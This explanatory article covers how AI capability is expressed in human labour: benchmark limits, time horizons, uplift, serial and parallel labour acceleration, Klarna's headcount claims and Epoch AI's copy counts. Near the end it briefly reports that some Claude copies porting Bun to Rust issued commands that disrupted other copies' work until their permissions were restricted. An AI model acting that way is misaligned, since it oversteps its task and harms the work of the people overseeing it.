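# Measuring AI capability in human labour: headcount equivalents, speedup factors and time horizons

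## Why AI capability is expressed in human work

Researchers, AI companies and forecasters often describe what an AI system can do in units of human labour. They give the time a skilled person would need for the tasks the system completes, the number of employees it is worth to an organisation, or the factor by which it speeds up people's work. Most published estimates concern software engineering and AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems. These estimates supplement benchmarks, an older kind of measure that scores a system on a fixed set of problems, usually by the percentage it solves.

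### What a benchmark score leaves open

If a system's score on a set of programming problems rises from 60% to 80%, it solves a third more problems and fails half as often. An employer still cannot tell how much more useful the system has become, because that depends on which problems it newly solves and how much work of that kind the employer has. The forum writer Lizka (2026) argues in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* that such scores can loosely rank systems but are a poor guide to how far apart they are, since the choice and weighting of problems is often subjective. Lizka's example is FrontierMath, a set of 300 difficult mathematics problems, where a 20-point gain means solving 60 more. The score alone cannot show whether a new training method improved the system's mathematics in general or whether the 60 problems were similar and all required one skill the system had lacked.

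The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* explains the problem using measurement theory. An interval scale has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. A ratio scale also has a true zero, as kelvin does, so "twice as much" is meaningful. A count of correct answers has both properties, but the ability being tested may have neither, so a pupil who scores six out of ten is not necessarily 50% better at maths than one who scores four.

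Tests also have floors and ceilings. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test where random guessing earns 25%, Understanding AI reports that the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 32.4% for GPT-2 and 43.9% for GPT-3 to 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. Scores levelled off after GPT-4 because they were close to that limit, so the small gains don't mean that progress had nearly stopped.

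People outside the field already measure work in hours and employees, and both have prices. For this reason, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the time a task takes humans as an intuitive measure for comparing models as far apart as GPT-2 and the systems of 2025. Most of them worked at METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), which tests AI systems. A second advantage, according to a review of capability metrics by METR (2026), is that if a system matched the same amount of human effort on every kind of task, one could predict its performance on a new task without testing it on that task.

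Measuring AI in human units does not provide a natural scale for capability itself. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* gives the example of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which could complete tasks that take humans 293 and 719 minutes respectively, with 50% success. If capability grew in proportion to those minutes, the step from one release to the next would exceed all the progress that led up to Opus 4.5. The essay favours money as the least bad measure, because what people will pay for a better model at least shows how much they value the improvement. Its objection to human units is weaker against claims about work than against claims about intelligence. The claim "this agent saves the firm thirty hours a week", for example, needs only a definition of the saving.

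### One engineer, three questions

Suppose an engineer at a software company starts to use a coding agent, a program built on a language model that can read a codebase, edit files and run tests with little supervision. The agent's capability can be expressed in human work in three ways. Its time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Its headcount equivalence is the growth in staff that would leave the company as well off without AI. Its speedup factor is how much faster it makes the work. The strictest version of this factor, serial labour acceleration, is how much faster everybody would have to work without AI to match what the company achieves with it.

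The same agent could have a time horizon of eight hours, do the work of two engineers and speed up a team by 1.5x, because these figures measure different things. A multiplier is therefore confusing when quoted without saying what it measures. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examines an apparent claim by Anthropic that its model Mythos Preview gave staff a fourfold productivity uplift. The claim could mean that the model helps as much as making all technical staff four times faster at everything they do, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that the median employee would take four times as long to do the present week's tasks without AI. This is a much weaker claim, since people take on tasks precisely because AI makes them quick. Redwood considers the first reading very unlikely to be true,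 but would bring its forecasts of automated AI research forward by years if it were.

### What a figure must state

Anyone reporting a figure of this kind must specify the question it answers, the reference worker, the baseline without AI, the scope of the work, the budget for running the AI, and the time people had to adapt to it. If a certain kind of repair takes an engineer eight hours without an AI agent and four with it, the speedup factor is two. A different choice on any of the points above would change that factor or how useful it is.

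The reference worker could be a median programmer, a leading expert, or a copy of the employee who does the job now, and the choice can greatly change the measurement. Kwa and colleagues gave real issues from one of METR's own code repositories to outside contractors, who were skilled professionals but did not know the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. One error took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. OpenAI's model o1 averaged 0.875 out of 1 on that issue, which counts as success on a 5-minute task if the maintainer is the reference worker, or on an 81-minute task if the contractor is. Over the whole small set, Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times fitted the models' results better. If a contractor needs five times as long as the engineer, her eight-hour repair takes him forty hours. With the agent, she is twice as fast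 as she is without it and ten times as fast as the contractor.

The baseline without AI depends on the year the engineer is working in. The post *Cyborg evals* argues that people used to AI are slower without it than engineers were before it existed, and illustrates this with a task that took 8 hours in 2024 and takes 20 now. Against those 20 hours, the engineer's four-hour repair counts as a 5x speedup. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a fixed unit to stop this drift, the hour of an unassisted engineer of 2022. One could also compare the new agent with the previous one. If the older agent brought the repair down to five hours, the new one adds only a factor of 1.25.

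A speedup factor is usually lower when it covers more of a person's work. If repairs fill 20 of the engineer's 40 hours a week, and the agent halves the time they take but doesn't help with anything else, her old week's work now takes 30 hours, a factor of 1.33 for the whole job. Redwood Research similarly guesses, with low confidence, that the factor at Anthropic is about 1.75 for research engineering and 1.55 for all the work of the staff. Estimates that cover only the tasks where people chose to use AI can be much higher. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) used a language model to judge 5,305 transcripts from seven technical staff, and found factors between about 1.5 and 13. METR treats these as a soft upper bound on the true gain, which it believes is substantially lower.

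The AI's budget matters because many systems do better when more is spent on them. METR cites AlphaCode, an earlier programming system, whose accuracy rose from near zero to over 15% with 1,000 tries per problem and over 30% with a million. If the engineer's time costs $100 an hour, the repair cost $800 before the agent halved the time it takes. With an agent that costs $40, the total is $440, and the employer gets 1.8 times as much for each dollar. With an agent that costs $500, the total is $900, so the employer pays more than before even though the repair takes half the time. A full account would include every cost, such as the computing bill for any experiments the agent runs. METR (2026) also uses spending itself as a measure. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget in dollars at which human and AI effort achieve the same progress. In METR's experience, agents tend to achieve more than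 people below that budget and less above it.

The condition most likely to be missing from published figures is how long people have had to adapt to the AI. In her first week the engineer may check every line the agent writes and need six hours for the repair, a factor of 1.33. Six months later she knows which jobs to hand over, her team has written better automatic tests, and she needs four hours, a factor of 2. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* allows about six months for adaptation. It keeps the model's fine-tuning and prompting fixed during that time, so that the figure reflects people's learning rather than improvements to the model. Its definition is unusual in covering all five points. The reference workers are the AI company's own employees, the baseline is the AI that was public in January 2023, the scope is AI R&D without hardware, and the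 company may spend as much on running the AI as on salaries.

### Uplift, and what a system can do alone

Uplift is the factor by which access to AI raises what a person or organisation gets done, compared with a stated baseline without it. The baseline is counterfactual, so an employer who watches an engineer use an AI agent cannot observe what she would have done without it. Researchers have to estimate this, for instance by asking her or by randomly assigning the tasks on which she may use AI. Random assignment has become harder because some developers refuse to work without AI. METR (2026) found that a growing number declined to take part in an experiment that began in August 2025 for this reason. METR thinks this likely biases its estimate of the speedup downwards, which would happen if the people who gain most from AI are the first to refuse.

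Anyone reporting an uplift figure also has to specify what increased. In its survey of AI use, METR (2026) asked separately about speed, the raw difference in how long tasks take, and value, defined as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". An engineer who writes twice as many internal reports in a day has gained speed, but very little value if nobody needed the reports.

None of this follows directly from what the agent can do by itself. Suppose an agent working alone completes half of all eight-hour repairs, and an engineer tries it on each repair and does the job by hand when it fails. If briefing the agent and checking its work takes her one hour, a repair takes five hours on average (one hour, plus eight hours half of the time), an uplift of 1.6x. If the briefing and checking take five hours, the average is nine, and the agent has slowed her down. The agent's time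 horizon is the same in both cases. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* calls a person working with an AI a "cyborg", and the difference in performance between the cyborg and the AI alone the "cyborg gap". When the gap closes, the human no longer contributes anything. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the same concern to whole companies, because most existing data on the automation of AI research come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much work AI takes over in practice.

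### Inputs that can and cannot replace each other

When a tool speeds up one part of the work, the gain in total output depends on the other parts. Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that relates output to the quantities of inputs such as labour and compute (computing power). The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising producer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per cent. It is zero for left and right shoes, since extra left shoes alone make no extra pairs, and high for butter and margarine, since a baker can use either.

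METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who spends eight hours a day on documents and pull requests (proposed changes to code). Each takes an hour, and she makes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. How much she gains from this same speedup depends on how well pull requests can substitute for documents. If every pull request needs its own document, a pair now takes an hour and a half, and she finishes 5.33 pairs instead of four, a gain of 33%. If pull requests can fully replace documents, she makes only pull requests and finishes 16 instead of eight items, a gain of 100%. METR's own illustration lies between these cases. It sets the value of the day's work at the square root of (documents × pull requests), which has an elasticity of substitution of one. She then makes four documents and eight pull requests, a gain of 41%.

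Labour and compute are the inputs to AI research that matter most here. Engineers who work faster may have to wait for the same machines, in which case compute limits progress, or they may learn as much from smaller experiments, in which case their labour replaces some of the compute. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* therefore warns that a fivefold acceleration of research labour need not make research five times as fast. Redwood Research leans towards a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of one. Under this function, adding labour to the same compute always yields more progress, but less than proportionally.

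## How much faster staff would have to work

When AI speeds up research staff, they also change what they work on. They start projects they would once have skipped and hand over jobs they used to do themselves, so comparing their hours before and after AI means comparing different work. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, instead asks how much faster the same people would have to work without the system for their company to do equally well, which avoids comparing tasks. He calls this factor AI R&D labour acceleration in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*, published by the end of 2024.

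### The definition, clause by clause

A system accelerates AI R&D labour by a factor of Y if it is as useful to an AI company, for making more powerful AI, as having its employees run Y times faster. Write V(s, A) for the value of the research that the staff do at s times their normal speed with the AI system A. Y is then the number for which

V(1, new system) = V(Y, AI public in January 2023).

Both sides have the same people and the same computers for experiments. On the left, the company has a limited budget for running the new system and about six months to get used to it.

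The two sides have to be equally useful, so unneeded work does not raise the factor, however much of it staff produce with AI. The work must also help make more powerful AI, so quicker replies to customers don't count.

The comparison imagines employees doing everything faster, so a system that only doubles the speed of coding does not count as a twofold speedup. It also assumes their skills stay the same. If the AI suggests a good idea, the idea's value depends on how much faster the staff would have had to work to find one as good.

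The budget covers inference, the computing that runs a trained model. A company may spend as much on inference as on salaries, so a payroll of $50 million a year allows another $50 million for AI assistance. Without a limit, a system could earn a high factor by making thousands of attempts at every problem, at a price no company would pay. A commenter on Greenblatt's post raised the same problem with measuring AI by the length of task it can do, since it may succeed only with enormous amounts of computing. One reply was that this may matter little in practice, because a system may be able to do only slightly more at an absurd price than at a reasonable one, and the next system may be able to do the rest at a reasonable price. Greenblatt's limit is still generous. A company that used all of it would pay twice as much for research labour as before, so at a factor of 1.5 each unit of work would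 cost a third more.

The baseline is fixed at two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the gains from successive systems accumulate. If three systems in a row each multiply the score by 1.3, the third scores about 2.2.

The six months keep slow adoption from counting against a system. But if a company replaces its best model every few months, its staff never use one model long enough to reach the full speedup, so any figure for a new model is partly a forecast.

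Greenblatt expects the speedup factors to carry over to other research that people can do entirely in software, if the results are as easy to measure as those of AI research and developers have optimised their systems for the work to the same degree.

### The shorter version

Greenblatt later simplified the definition in the Redwood Research post about Anthropic's model Mythos Preview. Suppose a company had to give up all AI assistance, or keep only the AI of 2020, but everyone there worked X times faster. The serial labour acceleration is the X at which the company would be indifferent between this and its present situation, considering only productivity and ignoring any difference in safety.

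A research director could estimate the acceleration from AI by imagining that she could trade it for faster staff. She would keep the AI if her staff would work 1.2 times as fast without it, but give it up if they would work four times as fast without tiring. If she can't decide at 1.6 times, the acceleration is 1.6x. Nobody can carry out this trade, so the accuracy of her estimate depends on how well she knows the company's work.

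The imagined speedup also covers thinking, writing and meetings, so a director who focuses mainly on the tasks AI has transformed will tend to give too high a number.

The shorter version, serial labour acceleration, has no standard budget and no six months of adaptation. It measures a company with its current tools, its current spending on them and what its staff have learned so far, whereas the original definition measures an AI system under standard conditions. Two companies with the same model could get different results because one has had it for six months and the other for a week. The change of baseline probably matters less, since the public AI of January 2023 could do little of a research engineer's work.

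Kwa (2026) applies the same test to researchers alone, in a note for METR on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. A serial researcher uplift of X means that AI is as useful as having all researchers do every activity X times faster. Greenblatt refers in one place to a company's technical employees and elsewhere to everyone who works there. The choice can change the result because, as Kwa points out, if AI mainly helped people whose jobs don't involve research, research would have sped up by less than the company's overall figure.

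### Why the measure stops at labour

Greenblatt is concerned about AI that greatly accelerates research, especially AI research, because this could quickly lead to far more capable systems. He chose to measure the labour input rather than the overall pace of AI progress because that pace depends on much besides the system's capability, including how far a shortage of compute holds research back and how much progress comes from more hardware rather than better algorithms.

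Suppose two forecasters agree that a system is worth as much as staff who work four times as fast. One believes that research output grows with the square root of the speed of labour, and concludes that research now runs twice as fast. The other believes that compute is a tighter limit and that output grows with the fourth root, so research runs only 41% faster. Labour acceleration lets them state their agreement about the system separately from their disagreement about the economics of research. Measuring progress in algorithms alone would remove the question of hardware growth, but the two forecasters would still disagree about how tightly compute limits research.

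Greenblatt wanted such a measure mainly for discussions of misalignment, the risk that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend. People in these discussions often need to say whether a safeguard would still work at a given level of capability. He found the existing scales unsuitable. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels were not defined above level 3 at the time, and the company planned to define the higher levels by the safeguards they would require. Descriptions of how intelligent a system seems leave room for radical disagreement, whereas labour acceleration could be measured, at least in principle.

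Greenblatt acknowledges that the factor still depends partly on outside circumstances. For example, if the price of computing halves while salaries stay the same, the budget buys twice as much inference, and the same model may get a higher factor.

### From 3x to systems that surpass experts

Greenblatt also uses the factor to name a level of capability, so a "3x AI" is one that accelerates AI R&D labour threefold. He guessed that such a system would seem about as intelligent as the weakest quarter of Google's newly hired junior engineers. It would know far more than they do, work much faster and be better at resolving software problems, but it would sometimes do very stupid things. Part of the speedup would come from working closely with people, as in a code editor with a built-in AI, and part from longer jobs that the system did by itself, occasionally asking for help.

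A 10x AI would seem as intelligent as the median engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic. It would still know more and work faster than a person, but would be somewhat less robust. Greenblatt gave a rough task length for each level and estimated its effect on overall AI progress, which is much smaller than the factor itself.

The way he matched factors to apparent intelligence now looks doubtful. A commenter thought that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, plausibly seemed as intelligent as a 60th-percentile junior hire at Google, well above the description of a 3x AI. Yet Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic's staff with Mythos Preview, a far more capable model, is only 1.55x. If both judgements are roughly right, a system can seem as bright as a good junior engineer and still add much less than he expected. This is a reason to keep the factor and treat the descriptions of intelligence as loose illustrations.

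Greenblatt defines his levels beyond 10x without a speedup factor. The next level is "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TEDAI), which is better than the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task that people can do remotely. It must also be at least twice as fast and cost no more than five times as much. The experts may use only the AI of January 2023, because otherwise they might pass each task to an AI, and the test would compare the AI with itself.

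The condition on cost was harder to set. Greenblatt first required the system to be half as expensive as the experts. He then noticed that once AI could replace experts, their wages would fall and the price of computing would rise until employers hardly cared which they used. He suggests that one could instead extrapolate from earlier trends to estimate what prices would have been without AI's effect on them.

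Greenblatt thinks that TEDAI might accelerate AI R&D labour more than 30x, but he calls the figure very unclear and considers the scale less helpful from this level up. Below this level, the factor reflects how much a system adds to the work of people who still contribute something. Once people contribute nothing, the factor depends on how cheaply and quickly copies of the system run and how well research divides into parallel work. The same system might be worth 30x at one price of computing and 100x at a lower price. It might also have ideas that the present staff would not reach at any speed, in which case no speedup of the staff would be worth as much to the company as the system.

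A further reason is that people understand systems beyond human experts even less well than systems just below expert level. Greenblatt gave no numbers for his last level, "very generally superhuman" AI. He expected 3x AIs to arrive more than a year before that level, but did not know how smoothly the factor would rise in between.

He later wished he had added a level for AI that can fully automate AI R&D. Such a system would probably come before TEDAI, which would also need to have no remaining weaknesses relative to human experts, for example in vision.

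### When AI makes the training data

Another commenter on Greenblatt's post tested the definition on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Developers train these models partly on data that other AI systems generate or grade. A company whose staff thought twice as fast but couldn't use AI for this might be unable to build an equally good reasoning model on the same budget, because the training method might not work at all. In that case the ordinary model that helped produce the data, perhaps GPT-4.1, was worth more to its developer than doubling everyone's speed, so by the definition it had already passed 2x. The commenter thought this plainly conflicted with what the scale was supposed to convey.

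The conclusion follows if every use of AI inside the company counts as usefulness. Greenblatt replied that he meant to count only work that employees might do themselves or would typically do. He pointed out that "using other AIs to generate data" would otherwise include reinforcement learning itself, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores. No employee would write those attempts, so they add nothing to the factor. If an AI writes test problems that an engineer would otherwise have written, the time saved does count.

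Greenblatt admitted that this makes the definition less precise. It is hardest to apply when AI does far more of a familiar job than people would have done. Suppose engineers would have written 100 test problems and an AI writes 100,000. The first 100 replace the engineers' work, but it is unclear how much of the rest counts as work they "might do".

The commenter replied that the narrower definition could now miss a system that is mediocre at the tasks people normally do but extremely good at mass-producing environments for reinforcement learning, which are tasks with a way to score each attempt. Such a system could score below 2x and still set off a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability, because better environments produce better models. The commenter thought this unlikely in the short term and accepted the new definition as reasonable for now.

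Under one proposed fix, a system would reach the 2x level if it doubled the speed of work that people would otherwise do, or if AI progress as a whole became more than 1.5 times as fast. The system that mass-produces environments would then qualify, but the threshold would again depend on compute and hardware, which Greenblatt wanted to avoid. A looser variant counts faster progress whatever its cause, so a company could pass the threshold by buying more chips.

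Greenblatt's other suggestion is to measure research engineering alone. Under the definition in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, AI accelerates research engineering by 2x if it is as valuable to the company as having all its research engineers work twice as fast on core research engineering tasks, including meetings and high-level software design as well as coding. The AI need not speed up every task, as long as its total benefit matches that of doubling the engineers' speed. Their output may rise by less than 2x, for instance if they have to wait for compute.

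This measure is easier to apply, because people know fairly well what research engineers do and could test the effect of AI in trials. It is less informative about research as a whole, since it leaves out everyone else's labour, and Greenblatt expects it to become less meaningful in the longer term. It also doesn't answer the commenter's second objection, because a system that mass-produces environments could still score low, although the narrower name makes people less likely to mistake the score for the system's whole effect.

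In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said that companies use "huge amounts of AI labor to build RL environments". He believes that this and better knowledge of which environments to build have improved these environments much more than additional human labour has. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, attributes much of the progress in coding to data from human experts. As a sign of what such data is worth, he cited a report that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize. Greenblatt answered that AI companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data. Patel replied that data could still be important despite its small share of spending, since oil is a small share of the economy but the economy could not run without it.

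If Greenblatt is right, current estimates of labour acceleration depend on how much of this work the estimator counts. An engineer considering how fast she would have to work without AI may think only of her own projects, not the environments. A director considering what the company would lose may include them all and arrive at a much higher factor for the same system.

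## How many employees a system is worth

Parallel labour acceleration, also known as headcount equivalence, compares AI with having more staff, whereas serial labour acceleration compares it with having faster staff. Redwood Research defines parallel labour acceleration as the factor X at which a company would be indifferent between keeping AI and multiplying its workforce by X without AI. The new employees have the same range of skills as the current staff and know the company equally well. If a firm with 200 engineers would need 300 to do as well without AI, the factor is 1.5, and AI is worth 100 engineers to the firm.

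Ordinary recruits don't know a company that well. METR's outside contractors were at least five times slower than its maintainers, so a manager who imagines ordinary recruits will greatly overestimate how many employees the system is worth.

Published headcounts are often replacement counts or copy counts instead. A replacement count is the number of people needed to do the tasks AI now does without it. A copy count is the number of human-speed AI workers that a company's computers could run. Suppose the firm with 200 engineers uses AI to answer support tickets that once took 20 people, and rents enough computing power to run 5,000 human-speed AI workers. Its replacement count is 20 and its copy count is 5,000, but the firm would need 100 more engineers to make up for losing the AI.

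### Klarna's customer-service assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in early 2024 that its customer-service assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time employees. The Decoder reports that the assistant, which runs on OpenAI's technology, handled 2.3 million conversations in one month, two thirds of all the company's customer chats.

The result depends heavily on how much agent time one assumes each conversation takes. Klarna also reported that customers now resolved their issues in under two minutes, compared with 11 before. If a human agent spent 11 minutes on each of the 2.3 million conversations, the total would be about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for about 2,600 people. At two minutes each, it would take fewer than 500 people. Klarna's figure of 700 implies about three minutes of an agent's time per conversation, which could well be right, since an agent can handle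 several chats at once.

Some of these conversations might never have taken place without an assistant available day and night in more than 35 languages. Klarna would not have hired anyone to handle those conversations, so they raise the replacement count more than the assistant's value. The count also doesn't reflect how well the assistant handled each conversation. At launch, Klarna claimed that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that quality had suffered. According to *Building an Agentic Enterprise*, the company then began hiring human agents again for emotional and complex cases, but kept the assistant for the rest.

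On a call about the third quarter of 2025, Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million (CX Dive, 2025). Klarna's workforce had fallen from 5,527 to 2,907 since 2022, mostly because the company did not replace people who left (Resultsense, 2025). That drop of 2,620 is about three times the 853 agents, but it covers every kind of job and began well before the assistant existed.

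AI can also take over work without eliminating any one job. In a survey of 1,106 employed American adults, listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, one in five said that AI now does work they once handed to a colleague or contractor. If AI takes over a tenth of the tasks of each of ten employees, a replacement count treats this as one full-time employee replaced, even though all ten are still on the payroll.

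### How many workers OpenAI's computers could run

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) is a copy count made for the research organisation Epoch AI. It first estimates how many tokens, the fragments of words that language models process, OpenAI's GPT-5 could generate in a day. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips for running its models, enough to generate 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A second estimate, based on usage data, was about 20 trillion, with 16 trillion from four billion ChatGPT messages of 4,000 tokens each and 4 trillion from software that calls the model directly. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion.

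Epoch AI then converted tokens into days of human work in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. On METR's software tasks, however, GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, a working day takes 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI's output equals that of 2.4 to 24 million workers. From both conversions, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's computing power by an estimate of the brain's gives a much lower figure of about 100,000 workers.

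Epoch AI warns that this doesn't mean OpenAI could do the jobs of seven million people, because the count covers only tasks AI can already do. Most of these machines are also in use answering customers. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the memory in AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on the most capable models. These figures measure capacity and don't account for the quality of the work. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, according to a summary in *Our latest work*.

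An enormous copy count may add little as long as some necessary tasks remain for humans. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives an upper limit for research. Let L be the number of human researchers, α the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which has to be below one here. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity cannot exceed that of

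L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

researchers without AI. If AI can do half of the tasks and σ is 0.5, this comes to 4L. A company with 1,000 researchers would then gain no more from seven million copies than from growing to 4,000 researchers. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be 100,000 researchers.

### Why more people are worth less than more speed

Redwood Research considers having X times the staff much less useful than having the same staff work X times as fast. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why this holds for research. A manufacturer with twice the workers, machines and land can make twice as many goods by duplicating what it already does. But if two research teams make the same discovery, the second copy is worth almost nothing, so additional researchers help only if they can find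 something different to do.

Many steps must also be done in sequence. Trammell imagines engineers trying to double a robot factory's productivity. They have to identify improvements, make them and test them, probably several times over, so no number of engineers could finish in ten minutes. Similarly, an AI company with more computers can run more experiments at once, but it can't use the results of one experiment to design the next until the first has finished. Faster staff would also have to wait for the computers, but they would shorten every step that people carry out.

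Large groups also have to divide up the work, learn from each other's results and fit the pieces together. Trammell expects this to be easier for AI agents than for people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experiment logs.

A formula can convert speedup into headcount while accounting for these losses. Suppose a workforce N times as large produces N^λ times as much, where λ is between 0 and 1. Suppose also that the original staff, working s times as fast, produce s times as much. A speedup of s is then equivalent to multiplying headcount by s^(1/λ). If λ is 0.5, output grows with the square root of headcount, so working 4 times as fast is equivalent to having 16 times as many people.

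| Exponent λ | Headcount equal to 1.55x speed | Headcount equal to 4x speed | Headcount equal to 10x speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 1.55x | 4x | 10x |
| 0.7 | 1.9x | 7.2x | 27x |
| 0.5 | 2.4x | 16x | 100x |
| 0.3 | 4.3x | 102x | 2,150x |

The 1.55x column corresponds to Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic's staff with Mythos Preview. At an exponent of 0.5, a company of 1,000 people with that speedup could claim that AI was worth 1,400 additional employees, and the speedup and the headcount would describe the same benefit. The exponent accounts only for the loss from adding people rather than speed. It doesn't account for a shortage of computers for experiments, which reduces the benefit of both.

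The exponents in the table are assumptions. Trammell writes that the limits on parallel research have barely been studied. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Researchers could then see at what point additional agents mostly repeat each other's work.

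Trammell also doubts that the usual formula works for very large groups, because it implies that enough people could speed up research by any amount. He argues that only a finite number of people can do useful work at once, and that better ways of dividing and combining work raise this number. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, could make use of at most 5,000, and has an exponent of 0.5. Hiring could speed up its research by at most about 2.2x, so an AI system that sped it up by 3x would have no headcount equivalent.

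### Which employee to count

Customer-service agents can usually stand in for one another, so Klarna's unit is fairly clear. The choice of unit matters much more in research. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, assumes that the best researchers are about 4 times as good as the median researcher at choosing worthwhile experiments, a skill called research taste.

Suppose a top researcher learns four times as much from each experiment as a median one, and their company has enough computing power for 100 experiments a month. If she chooses the experiments, the company learns as much as it would from 400 chosen by a median researcher. Hiring more median researchers won't close the gap, because the company can't run more experiments and the new people choose no better. With unlimited computing power, median researchers could make up for poorer choices by running more experiments.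 If their combined output grew with the number of researchers raised to the power 0.5, it would take 16 of them to match her.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* also describes the returns to skill as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people contribute far more than the rest. Greenblatt thinks the best research scientist at an AI company is much better than the median one at using computing power and making progress.

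Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein, because copies of one mind tend to make the same mistakes. He considers this a severe limitation of current AI systems, but expects developers to make them more diverse eventually.

Under Redwood's definition, the added employees have the same mix of skills as the current staff. If a company with ten top researchers doubles in size, it gets ten more of them. This makes each added employee more valuable than a median worker, so AI is equivalent to fewer employees than it would be if the company could add only median workers. METR asks workers how many copies of themselves AI is worth, so the unit of labour is different for each respondent.

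### Copies, speed and quality

Greenblatt describes a future AI workforce by its number of copies, their speed and their quality. He guesses that by the time AI can fully automate AI R&D, a company could run 20,000 copies at 50 times human speed, each roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. Multiplying copies by speed gives 1,000,000 human researcher equivalents.

A million researchers at normal speed would accomplish less than 20,000 copies working 50 times faster, even though headcount times speed is the same for both. If output grows with the square root of headcount (an exponent of 0.5), the million researchers would produce 1,000 times as much as one researcher, while the fast copies would produce about 7,100 times as much (50 times the square root of 20,000). Greenblatt allows for this difference by describing the AIs as a million researchers who can merge groups of 50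 into one person thinking 50 times faster.

The 50x is a product of several guesses, and only a factor of 5 comes from direct speed. Greenblatt multiplies this by 3 because AI can work at all hours without tiring, by 2 for better coordination, and by 2 for adjusting how much computing each task gets or switching to a cheaper, faster model. The product is 60, which he rounds down to 50. With direct speed alone, the total would be 100,000 researchers instead of a million. The factor for coordination arguably belongs with the number of copies, because it reflects how well the copies work together.

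The headcount also depends on the speed assumed for a human. The *Compute Forecast* of AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, projected that a leading company would run about a million copies of superintelligent AI by the end of 2027 on 6% of its computing power. The copies would think at 50 times human speed, which the forecast equates with 500 words a second. That implies a human speed of 600 words a minute. With Epoch AI's figure of 380 words a minute, the same copies would be 79 times as fast as people, and multiplying copies by speed would give 79 million workers rather than 50 million.

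Multiplying the number of copies by their speed leaves out how skilled the copies are. Greenblatt estimates what the company would gain from each tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as the extra computing power that would have the same effect. It might get 3 times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed and a 20-fold improvement in rank among human professionals, for instance from 1,000th best to 50th. After six such increases, it would have about 20 million copies working at 200 times human speed, equivalent to 4 billion workers. This total would be the same if the copies had not become any more skilled.

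Rank is also hard to interpret near the top. In a profession of two million people, someone four standard deviations above the median ranks about 63rd, and someone five above ranks first. Greenblatt therefore prefers to count standard deviations. He expects about 1.2 for each tenfold increase, partly because GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people. After six increases, his AI researchers would be about six standard deviations beyond the best humans. He calls the exercise speculative and thinks the benefits of additional skill may shrink quickly beyond the human range. If they don't, perhaps no number of human researchers could do the work of these AI researchers.

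### What the Bun port was worth

Bun is a program for running and building software written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used Anthropic's AI, Claude, to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had caused crashes. He supervised up to about 64 copies of Claude at a time, mostly a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He merged the Rust version after 11 days, when it passed all of Bun's tests.

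The task was well suited to parallel work because the copies could translate 1,448 files separately, and an existing test suite with about a million checks showed whether the new program behaved like the old one. But within two minutes of the first full run, some copies were issuing commands that disrupted the others' work, and Sumner had to restrict what they could do. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* adds that such a project needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well.

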